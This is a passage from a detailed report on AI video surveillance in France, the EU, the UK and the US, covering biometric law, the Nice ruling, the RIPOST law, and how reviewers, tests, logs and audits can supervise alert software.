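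Suppose an intrusion system should catch 90 per cent of the people who step onto a track, ε is 1, and the bound covers the whole time a person is there. The system then gives no alert in 10 per cent of the cases where somebody is on the track. Under the formula, having no alert can be at most 2.72 times as likely when the track is empty, so at most 27 per cent. The system would therefore have to give a false alert in at least 73 per cent of the cases where nobody is there.

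Differential privacy is meant to hide whether any one person is present, and a useful intrusion alert reveals almost exactly that. If a system gives an alert in 90 per cent of cases with a person and in 0.01 per cent of cases without one, an alert is 9,000 times as likely when the person is there, which corresponds to an ε of about 9.1. Better engineering cannot remove this conflict, because the purpose of the alert is to reveal that one person is there.

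An operator can still use both kinds of output, sending noisy totals to planners and keeping individual alerts in the control room, where the reviewer deletes any that turn out to be wrong. Protection for the people in those alerts has to come from limits on what the system may look for and how anyone may use the results.

### Whether appearance matching is biometric

The main dispute in France is whether software without facial recognition processes biometric data. La Quadrature du Net calls the French trial biometric surveillance, arguing that software identifies people when it uses their bodies or movements to pick them out of a crowd, even without a name. French officials and suppliers say that software without facial recognition identifies nobody.

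The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines biometric data as data that come from specific technical processing, relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. Much stricter rules apply when an organisation uses such data to identify someone uniquely.

The EU's AI Act has a broader definition of biometric data, which does not require unique identification. But it defines biometric identification more narrowly, as recognition that establishes a person's identity by comparing their biometric data with data stored in a database. Software could therefore process biometric data under the Act without carrying out biometric identification.

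Intrusion alerts give little support to La Quadrature du Net's view. The software only checks whether somebody is inside the zone, and it would respond the same way to anyone else there. It does not need to recognise the person on another camera or another day.

Re-identification is a much stronger case, because its purpose is to find the same person again. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considers a similar use in its *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2020). If a shop stores biometric templates to notice when a customer comes back or enters another area, the Board considers the purpose to be unique identification, even if the shop only wants to show the customer more advertisements. So suppliers can't rely on the lack of a name alone to settle the question.

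Suppliers have a better argument about clothing, because a red coat isn't a physical characteristic of its wearer. Appearance vectors depend heavily on clothes, but the network may also use height, build or gait, and the vector doesn't separate these from the coat. A regulator could ask suppliers to test the software on the same people in different clothes. If the software still matched them much more often than chance, the supplier could hardly claim that it used only clothing.

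The French trial's rules largely avoid this argument by prohibiting more than facial recognition. An amendment to the shops bill, published by the Assemblée nationale, repeats provisions of the 2023 trial law that exclude biometric identification systems, any biometric data, facial recognition and automated links with other personal data. A supplier adding appearance matching to the trial would therefore have to show that the matching used no biometric data, and would probably also have to explain the links between sightings.

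### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025. It prohibits the use of real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement in places open to the public, apart from three exceptions. The police may use it, where strictly necessary, for:

- a targeted search for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- the prevention of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or of a genuine present or foreseeable terrorist threat
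- the search for a suspect in one of the serious offences listed in the Act, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the national maximum sentence is at least four years

The Act allows these uses only in member states that have passed a law permitting them. The police also need approval for each use from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding. In an urgent case they may begin without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for.

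"Real-time" includes short delays, so the police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a minute before they run the comparison. The ban does not cover a search of last week's recordings, though the Act classes such a search as high-risk and imposes other conditions. A number plate can lead to a name just as quickly, but it is not a biometric characteristic, so the ban does not cover plate readers either.

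The ban also doesn't cover private security. A supermarket that compares customers with a list of suspected thieves isn't carrying out law enforcement unless it acts on behalf of the authorities, so the GDPR applies instead. An intrusion alert at a station falls outside Article 5 because the software doesn't compare anyone with a database.

### CNIL and the cars outside schools in Nice

A use that Article 5 doesn't prohibit may still be unlawful. *Intelligence artificielle et vidéosurveillance entre controverses et défis juridiques* (Conerardy and Estanol, 2024) quotes a broad definition of "augmented" and "biometric" cameras as those combined with software that automatically processes images and extracts information from the video. CNIL distinguished the two in its July 2022 position. A camera is biometric if the system uses bodily or behavioural characteristics to identify a person uniquely.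 An augmented camera may only classify or count, but CNIL considers even this different in nature from ordinary video surveillance, because the system analyses people as well as filming them.

CNIL concluded that public authorities need a specific law before they may use augmented cameras to detect offences on the street. It was more open to statistical uses, provided the system produces anonymous totals. For other uses, the right to object is hard to exercise because a person cannot easily opt out of a camera's view. In a 2020 test of mask-counting software at the Châtelet station, passengers who objected were supposed to shake their heads, which CNIL did not consider a workable way to exercise that right.

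Nice tested the demand for a specific law with a modest use of software, which checked for cars parked illegally outside schools during opening hours and alerted the municipal police. CNIL inspected the city in April 2023 and in November 2024 formally required it to submit an impact assessment and request an opinion. In May 2025 CNIL decided that current law did not permit the school system. Nice took the case to France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État (2026), which ruled against the city on 30 January 2026.

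The court held that permission to film the street doesn't include permission to analyse the images systematically and automatically unless a law expressly provides for it, and it found no law that did. The city of Nice had reasonably argued that the statute on public cameras lists detecting traffic offences as a permitted purpose, and that the software wasn't a high-risk system under the AI Act, but the court held that neither point was enough.

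Software therefore needs a new law before it may continuously watch a camera and report badly parked cars, although a municipal officer may already do this with the same camera. Without this requirement, a city with permission to film could have added any of the functions described earlier without asking Parliament, though the requirement can look excessive for a badly parked car. The ruling also makes the biometric dispute less important on French streets, because the city needed a specific law even though its software looked for vehicles and not faces.

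The court did not decide whether the system would be proportionate if Parliament authorised it. Nice had challenged only CNIL's position on the school zone, and the court did not assess how accurate the software was or how many children it might have protected.

### What RIPOST permits

RIPOST gives French authorities the express permission that Nice lacked, but only for certain risks. The joint committee's text, printed by the Assemblée nationale (2026) in July, allows software to analyse video solely to prevent terrorism or serious harm to people. The software may only detect predetermined events in real time and report them to the security services. A car parked outside a school wouldn't normally qualify, so RIPOST doesn't simply reverse the Nice ruling.

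The new law reaches well beyond the original events. It covers buildings and places open to the public that face a particular risk, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. The interior minister decides which places go on the list. The law also covers their surroundings, public transport and images from drones. Authorisations had different time limits in the joint committee's text:

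| Where the images come from | Longest authorisation in the July text |
|---|---|
| Events, their surroundings and transport | One month, renewable |
| Listed places at permanent risk | As long as the permit for the cameras |
| Listed places at risk because of exceptional circumstances | Three months, renewable |
| Drones | As long as the permit for the drone flight |

The second row is the most far-reaching, because a camera permit normally lasts five years. In every case, the authorities must suspend the analysis as soon as the conditions for it no longer apply.

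The Constitutional Council approved most of the law on 14 August 2026, in decision 2026-915 DC, but limited the video trial. La Gazette France's *Sécurité du quotidien* reports that the extension of the trial "cannot exceed three months". Taken literally, this would end the trial in November 2026. But La Quadrature du Net's September account of the final law describes a trial until 2030, with authorisations of up to three months that the authorities can renew as long as the threat lasts. The limit therefore probably applies to each authorisation, and would mainly affect places at permanent risk.

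If that is right, a large station would need about 17 successive authorisations to keep the software running from September 2026 until the end of 2030. La Quadrature du Net regards this as nearly permanent surveillance. The renewals could still make a difference if officials ask each time what the software has found and whether the risk remains, but officials can also come to sign them as a matter of routine.

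Protests are a particular concern. One group of deputies proposed an amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, to bar the software from political and trade-union gatherings, but the joint committee's article contains no such exclusion. It covers sporting, recreational and cultural gatherings "or events" at particular risk, and a large demonstration could plausibly count as an event. The bans on biometrics and on links to other data would still apply, but an alert about crowd movement could lead the police to act against a march.

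Another, much narrower article of the bill lets road operators mount cameras on their service vehicles for a five-year trial. The software may analyse only the paths and speeds of vehicles, to warn drivers and road workers of danger. The article forbids facial recognition and automated links with other data, and it requires operators to delete or anonymise recordings with personal data after 30 days unless they need them for legal or disciplinary proceedings. The Council struck out body cameras for road workers, but after its decision the transport minister still listed the vehicle cameras among the measures.

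### London and Oakland

British police introduced live facial recognition without a statute written for it. They have relied on their general common-law powers, together with data-protection, human-rights and equality law and national police guidance. Ed Bridges, whose face South Wales Police had probably scanned twice, challenged the force's use of the technology in court. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that use unlawful, partly because the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had also not done enough to check whether the software was biased.

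The court did not ban the technology. Police forces responded with more detailed policies on watchlists and locations, and the College of Policing issued national guidance in 2022. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework. At the time, a senior police officer could approve a deployment, whereas Article 5 requires approval from a court or an independent authority.

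The Metropolitan Police's watchlist of about 18,000 people would be hard to fit into the EU exceptions. The force may include people wanted by the courts and people under certain court orders, many of whom wouldn't be suspected of an offence the Act lists. An EU force could still search for a murder suspect at a station, but it would need a national law and a decision about that particular search. London's approach finds more wanted people, but it scans large crowds for reasons that are often less serious.

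Oakland restricts facial recognition more than the EU does. Its 2018 surveillance ordinance requires the police to get the city council's approval before acquiring surveillance technology, and to produce a written use policy, an impact assessment and an annual report. In 2019 the council banned city departments from using facial recognition, and a later amendment extended the ban to other remote biometric recognition. Unlike Article 5, the ban has no exceptions for terrorism or missing people.

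City staff in Oakland don't break the ordinance if they receive a face match by accident, as long as they did not ask for it and they record receiving it. Those conditions would make an arrangement like the one in New Orleans, where officers received matches from a private network on their phones, difficult to defend. The ordinance doesn't stop a shop from using facial recognition for its own purposes. Portland, Oregon, passed a separate law against private use in places such as shops and restaurants.

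Oakland's ban on the city's use of face recognition also does not stop the police from reading number plates with the council's approval. Plate readers can record a car's location, with the date, hundreds of times in a year, and the plate links every record to the vehicle's registered owner.

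## What working supervision requires

European law requires human supervision of many of these systems, but it sets no limit on how many alerts one person may handle. A deployer could comply with much of the wording and still leave a reviewer without enough time to check each alert properly.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can supervise them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse the output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires deployers to assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and keep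 the logs they control for at least six months.

For remote biometric identification, such as comparing passers-by with a watchlist, Article 14 does not allow the deployer to act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The police might therefore need only one person to confirm a match before arresting someone, while a shop with a lawful face watchlist would need two people to confirm a match before acting on it.

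A second person helps most when the two people make different mistakes. In the earlier example, an officer accepted 80 per cent of true matches and 20 per cent of false ones. If two such officers judge independently and both must agree, they accept 64 per cent of true matches and only 4 per cent of false ones. If both find the same faces confusing, the second check removes far fewer false matches. The second check takes little staff time where alerts are rare, as in London, where police had about ten face alerts per deployment in 2026.

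These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, moving the start date for biometric identification from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Many of the alerts described earlier may never fall under these duties, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers remote biometric identification but doesn't mention software that only reports a person on a railway track or an unattended bag.

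Two older laws cover automated decisions, whatever software a deployer uses. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which covers the police and criminal justice, requires member states to prohibit such decisions unless a law authorises them and guarantees at least the right to human intervention.

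For a decision not to count as "solely" automated, EU privacy regulators' guidelines require meaningful involvement by a person with the authority and competence to change it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, ruling in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The court was not ruling on cameras, but by analogy, a deployer whose guards eject everyone the software flags could have trouble arguing that the guards made the decision.

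Article 10 of the French law of 19 May 2023 is stricter in one respect. An alert may only draw attention to an event and cannot by itself justify any individual decision or prosecution, whether or not the effect on the person is significant. The software must remain under human control and record its alerts automatically, and there must be a defined way to interrupt it at any moment. A decree allows only authorised and trained staff to use the alerts, and requires deployers to keep, for 12 months, logs of who consulted or passed on data.

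None of these texts sets a minimum time for a review, a maximum number of alerts per person or an acceptable share of missed events. Article 14 doesn't specify whether two people who look at the same screen with the same "match" label have verified the match "separately". Article 10 doesn't define "individual decision". A ban from a station clearly counts as one, but it is less clear whether sending a guard to look at somebody does. Deployers have to settle these questions themselves, preferably in writing and before the first alert.

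### Tests that can find missed events

An alert log contains only what the software reported, so a deployer needs another way to find what it missed. The most direct method is to stage events. A staff member leaves a bag in the hall or walks into a closed area, and a colleague notes whether an alert follows. This tests the actual cameras, zones and thresholds that the site will use.

If the software misses a share m of such events, the chance that it detects 30 in a row is

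(1 − m)³⁰

With a miss rate of 10 per cent, that chance is about 4 per cent. To find the highest miss rate that is still compatible with 30 detections out of 30, the deployer sets the chance at 5 per cent:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5 per cent

If a deployer stages 30 events and all of them produce alerts, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate for such events is below about 10 per cent. One miss in 30 raises that upper limit to about 15 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 5 per cent, the software would have to detect 59 events out of 59, and for 1 per cent it would have to detect 299 out of 299.

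The calculation assumes that the 30 events are independent and typical of real ones. Thirty walks by the same guard past the same camera on a sunny morning are close to a single test repeated 30 times. Spreading the 30 events over ten cameras covers more of the site but tests each camera only three times. A camera that detects all three events could still have a miss rate as high as 63 per cent.

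Staff also can't safely or realistically imitate some of the events that matter most. Crawling under a locomotive to test the software is too dangerous, and a few dozen employees walking quickly across a hall don't move like a frightened crowd. People who know about the test may stand upright in good light, unlike someone who is hiding. A deployer can reduce this problem by varying the clothing, time, weather and route, but the results apply only to the kinds of events it has staged.

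The French trial shows that staged tests may also need legal permission. According to the Comité d'évaluation, RATP refused to test crowd-movement detection with its own staff in a closed station because it wasn't sure the law allowed it. A law that requires realistic tests could remove that doubt by expressly permitting them outside public events.

Searching random footage is a poor way to find rare events that the detector missed. Three hundred cameras produce 7,200 hours of video a day. If five real events occur in that time, a random sample of 100 hours contains 0.07 events on average, so staff would usually watch all of it and learn almost nothing about recall. Staff can learn more by searching footage from times and places where events are likely, or by saving moments that scored just below the threshold. These near misses show what a slightly lower threshold would have caught, but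 they don't include people the detector missed entirely.

Deployers can also compare alerts with reports from drivers, station staff and passengers. Suppose these reports list 20 intrusions in view of the analysed cameras in a month, and the software gave alerts for 15 of them and for 15 other real intrusions that nobody had reported. Its estimated recall is 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent. Since it detected 30 intrusions in all, the estimated total is 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40. The reports and the software together found 35 of these, so both would have missed about five.

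This estimate assumes that people and software detect events independently. In practice, both detect a person under a lamp more easily than one in the dark, so the real number of intrusions is probably higher than estimated, and recall lower. Deployers can still track the figure each month, with little extra work if staff already write incident reports.

Staged events can also test the reviewer, if the reviewer doesn't know about them. If the software reports all 30 staged intrusions but the reviewer forwards only 27, the process as a whole has missed three, all at the review step. Somebody who knows about the test must be able to call off the response before a guard or patrol sets out.

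### When to stop, and who may refuse

Article 10 requires a way to interrupt the software, but staff also need to know when to use it. It helps to write the conditions down beforehand, since few people will want to switch off a safety system on their own judgement in the middle of a concert. A deployer could, for example, require staff to:

- stop one type of alert on a camera after ten wrong ones in a row
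- stop analysis on a camera that has moved until somebody has recalibrated it
- switch off the lowest-priority cameras if an alert has waited more than five minutes
- stop automatic actions if the equipment for cancelling them fails

The limits have to suit the event. If one alert in four is correct, the chance that ten alerts in a row are all wrong is about 6 per cent (0.75¹⁰), so such a run suggests a fault. If only one alert in 59 is correct, as in the earlier example, the chance is 84 per cent, and a rule that switches off a camera after ten wrong alerts in a row would switch off almost every camera on the first day. The deployer would then have to decide whether the function is worth running.

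Training in the French trial was short. The Paris police gave operators a two-hour course on settings and record-keeping, and relied on basic police training for ethics and civil liberties. RATP's software course took about an hour, with an additional session on data protection. SNCF gave three two-hour modules, one of them on ethics, which the decree didn't require. In Cannes, the provider gave a day of training before each event.

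The Comité d’évaluation attributes the short technical training to the software's ease of use. Clicking through alerts is quick to learn, but recognising a wrong one takes practice, especially where most are right. An extra hour with real clips from the site, including wrong alerts and events the software missed, would probably help more than another hour on the menus.

Reviewers also need permission to reject alerts. At RATP, they checked doubtful cases in pairs and could consult the security control room. A deployer undermines that permission if it rewards reviewers for the number of alerts they forward, or requires a written justification only when they reject one, because both make approval the easier choice.

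The decree allowed municipal police officers in Cannes to review alerts, but not the town's civilian camera operators, who knew the cameras and already watched them every day. The town wanted this changed, partly because reviewing alerts took officers off the street. The Comité d'évaluation replied that watching the screens is central to police work, since it can lead to the use of force and may produce evidence. The town has the better argument about skill. A possible compromise would be to let civilian operators reject alerts but require an officer to order any intervention.

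### How many reviewers

The number of reviewers kept busy is

alerts per hour × minutes per alert ÷ 60

If 110 alerts arrive each hour and each takes two minutes to handle, keeping up requires 3.7 people working continuously (110 × 2 ÷ 60). This is a realistic load for a badly adjusted system, since the Cannes festival averaged 119 alerts an hour. The one officer on duty there could have handled 30 an hour at two minutes each.

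Four reviewers can handle 120 alerts an hour, so on paper they are enough. But alerts don't arrive at even intervals, and some take longer than others. If both vary at random, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before a review starts:

average wait = chance of having to wait × minutes per alert ÷ (reviewers − reviewers kept busy)

| Reviewers on duty | Chance that an alert has to wait | Average wait |
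|---|---|---|
| 4 | 82% | 4.9 minutes |
| 5 | 43% | 39 seconds |
| 6 | 21% | 11 seconds |

A five-minute wait is long if somebody is on the track. Adding a fifth reviewer cuts the wait by almost nine-tenths, even though that reviewer seems to have little to do according to the first formula.

Four reviewers have little spare capacity, so they recover slowly from a surge. If 150 alerts arrive in the hour after a concert, about 30 are still unreviewed when that hour ends. When the rate falls back to 110 an hour, the reviewers can clear only ten of the backlog each hour, so it lasts another three hours. Five reviewers could handle 150 an hour with little or no backlog.

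These figures cover only the people at the desks at any one time. With a 35-hour week, staffing one desk around the clock takes 4.8 employees, so four desks need about 19 and five need 24, before allowing for holidays, sickness and breaks. For comparison, Aulnay's whole control room has 23 staff.

The alternatives are to raise thresholds or analyse fewer cameras. Suppose 12 real events occur each hour and the software reports 10 of them, along with 100 false alerts. The next table shows what might happen under each option. The numbers are invented, and each deployer would have to measure its own.

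| Option | Alerts an hour | Reviewers kept busy | Real events without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the settings and add staff | 110 | 3.7 | 2 of 12 |
| Raise thresholds | 58 | 1.9 | 4 of 12 |
| Switch off half the cameras, chosen well | 59 | 2.0 | 3 of 12 |
| Switch off half the cameras at random | 55 | 1.8 | 7 of 12 |

Adding staff is the only option that loses no alerts, but it is expensive, and reviewers still spend most of their time on false alerts. Raising thresholds is the cheapest option and the easiest to overdo, because reviewers notice the lighter workload at once but can't see the two additional events that no longer trigger an alert. Switching off cameras also leaves a gap, but everyone knows which places the software no longer covers, and a guard can patrol them.

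Fewer cameras won't help much if the remaining ones are badly set up. During the festival in Cannes, each of the 17 cameras produced about seven alerts an hour, or about 119 in total. SNCF analysed up to 300 streams and had 1,552 alerts in 56 days, fewer than two an hour while its reviewers were on duty, and it needed no additional staff. The comparison isn't exact because the two sites used different products and looked for different events. Still, it suggests that a deployer with 119 alerts an hour should check its zones and choice of events before hiring anyone.

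### Pausing a camera and cancelling an alert

A puddle at RATP could set off 120 alerts an hour, which would keep four reviewers busy at two minutes per alert. The software in the trial didn't let reviewers pause an individual camera for a set time without calling an administrator, and the Comité d'évaluation concluded that it should have.

A pause should end automatically, because a reviewer who goes home may forget that the camera is paused. The screen should show which cameras are paused, and the reviewer should be able to pause only the faulty function. If a puddle on a platform triggers false alerts about bags, for example, the reviewer should be able to stop those alerts and keep the ones about people on the track.

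Fewer people should be able to change settings permanently than temporarily. *Beyond the Interface* (Mafi, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) analysed interviews and group discussions with security staff, police and business owners, who wanted to know how a system generates its alerts but preferred to leave the core settings to designated staff. For example, a reviewer could pause a camera for an hour, but only a designated colleague could permanently raise its threshold.

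Cancelling an alert is harder than pausing a camera because people may already be acting on the alert. At Kenwood High School, 15 people received the alert and one overlooked its cancellation. If each recipient independently has a 95 per cent chance of noticing a cancellation in time, the chance that all 15 notice it is 46 per cent (0.95¹⁵). With three recipients, it is 86 per cent.

The deployer should send unreviewed alerts to as few people as possible, and when a reviewer cancels an alert, it should change on every screen. Anyone who has already called the police or sent a guard needs a phone call, and the reviewer should keep the case open until that person confirms the cancellation. If the alert triggered an automatic action, cancelling it must also undo that action where possible, for instance by unlocking a door that the system locked.

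### Logs, audits and complaints

Article 10 required automatic recording of alerts. The Paris police's software couldn't generate the required log of alerts and how staff had handled them, so operators had to fill in an Excel file while new alerts came in. Cannes began with a handwritten register and later introduced an electronic log with its own window. A log that reviewers fill in manually is likely to be least complete in the busiest hours, when mistakes are also most likely.

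The software can automatically record most of what matters, including when an alert arrived, who opened it and when, which settings were in use, and who received the alert or its cancellation. The reviewer needs to add only a verdict and, later, the outcome. The log should also include times when a camera was paused or disconnected, because otherwise nobody can tell a quiet night from one when the video wasn't analyzed.

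A log of alerts is of limited use without the video. RATP kept the trial's video for only 24 hours, which protects passengers' privacy but prevents an auditor from checking a month later whether an alert was right. A deployer could keep a small random sample of clips for longer, with strict limits on who may watch them. It would also have to keep clips of alerts that led staff to stop somebody, since that person may want to challenge the stop.

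An outside auditor, not the deployer, should choose which alerts to sample, and should judge each clip before seeing the reviewer's verdict. If about 75 per cent of alerts are correct, a sample of 200 gives an estimate of that share accurate to within about 6 percentage points. Forwarded alerts don't include real events that reviewers dismissed, so the sample must also include rejected alerts, and the auditor should stage some events.

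Auditors also need to know where the system is running. The Paris police did not tell the Comité d'évaluation in time about some Olympic sites, including the Palace of Versailles and the park at La Courneuve. The committee says cooperation later improved, but an auditor entitled to see the list of active cameras would not have had to depend on police cooperation.

French criminal courts accept almost any kind of evidence, so video analytics alerts could become evidence once a pilot's restrictions end. For this reason, Bouadi and Lelieur (2024), in *Algorithmic detection of 'abnormal events' during the Paris Olympic and Paralympic Games*, compare video analytics with breathalysers, which French courts already hold to a stricter standard. They cite a 2019 ruling by France's highest criminal court that the parties must be able to debate which body carried out a breathalyser's periodic check.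 A similar rule for video analytics would require a named body to test the camera and its settings regularly, although a change of light can affect a camera within minutes.

Complaints are a poor measure of harm, because most people never learn that they triggered an alert. During the Olympics, SNCF received no requests for information about the trial or for access to personal data, and only 32 people viewed its web page about the trial. The Comité d'évaluation says people may have overlooked the small posters or may not have felt affected. In its survey, 61 per cent had heard of the trial, but only about one in five said they knew exactly what it was.

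A workable complaints route would start when staff stop someone. If an alert played a part, staff should tell the person and give them a reference number, so they don't have to guess which camera or company was involved. Someone other than the original reviewer should then examine the clip and have the power to correct the record, remove a watchlist entry and inform everyone who received the alert.

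The Comité d’évaluation cites a 2024 ruling by the Conseil d'État on devices that automatically locate parked cars for French parking enforcement. If a driver disputes the location, the authority must check the photographs. It must accept any sufficiently well-argued appeal if it has no time-stamped picture showing the vehicle in its surroundings, or if the pictures don't settle the question. Applying this rule to video alerts would give deployers a strong reason to keep proper records.

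Supervision also requires timely publication. The order authorising the Paris police to use the software at the start of the Olympics was dated 25 July 2024, but the police headquarters published it five days later, when the software was already running. Anyone who wanted a court to stop its use could not read the order in time.

### Reviewers' answers as training data

Every alert that a reviewer judges is also a labelled example that can be used to improve the software. Mafi and colleagues describe a system that uploads each suspicious clip, five to ten seconds long, and notifies the users, who answer a yes-or-no question about it. The system stores the first answer as +1 or −1 and removes the clip from everyone else's queue, because the designers found one answer per event sufficient. The model is then trained further on these answers, mainly to reduce false alarms and adapt it to the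 site.

Training the model on reviewers' answers can work well for mistakes that people easily recognise. If reviewers reject 50 alerts about the same bench, the model can learn that it isn't a bag. Short clips and a single button keep the work manageable, and reviewers may be more patient with a system that improves because of their answers.

The system shows reviewers only the clips that the detector has selected. On a test set with 40 real events, Mafi and colleagues' detector found 30, missed 10 and gave 11 false alerts. In live use, reviewers could have corrected the 11 false alerts, but they would not have seen the 10 missed events. Training on their answers could make the model raise fewer alerts without helping it detect the kinds of events it had missed, so precision could rise while recall fell.

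Reviewers' own mistakes enter the model too. Suppose they judge 1,000 alerts, of which 200 are correct. They reject 30 per cent of the correct ones, as people did with rare targets in the luggage experiment, and accept 5 per cent of the false ones. The stored answers then look like this:

| | Stored as +1 | Stored as −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Real events | 140 | 60 |
| False alerts | 40 | 760 |

About 22 per cent of the positive examples are wrong, and 60 real events now train the model not to send alerts. If those 60 are a random mix, the damage may be small. But if most of them show people in dark clothes at the far end of a platform, because reviewers find them hard to see, the model may learn to ignore such people. It would then stop sending alerts about them, so reviewers could no longer correct the error.

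Having several people review each clip helps only if they make different mistakes. With three independent reviewers who each reject 30 per cent of real events, the majority still rejects 22 per cent. If each rejects only 10 per cent, the majority rejects about 3 per cent. Three reviews of every clip would triple the work. It takes less work to show a random tenth of the clips to a second reviewer, who doesn't see the first answer, and to examine the disagreements before using any of the labels.

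A single yes-or-no answer also mixes up whether the event happened and whether anyone needed to act. A reviewer may press "no" because the software mistook a shadow for a person, or because it correctly detected a person on the track who is an authorised worker. RATP's reviewers forwarded only 14 of 1,569 correct alerts during the Olympics. If forwarding had been used as the training label, the other 1,555 correct detections would have been marked as mistakes. Reviewers should therefore answer the two questions separately, with "can't tell" as a third choice for each.

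The French trial avoided these problems by using software that didn't learn from live video. Article 10 allowed deployers' images to be used as training data for up to 12 months, but according to Bouadi and Lelieur, the decree required a new design phase if the software needed improvement during use. This slowed improvement, but it also meant that a reviewer's mistake could not change what the software detected the next day.

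A deployer that wants to use feedback can keep most of that protection by collecting answers continuously but updating the model only at intervals. Before each update, it should run the old and new versions on the same clips. These should include staged events and real ones that the software once missed, with labels that several people have agreed on. If the new version gives half as many false alerts but misses three intrusions that the old one caught, a named person has to decide whether to install it, and must be able to return to the old version.
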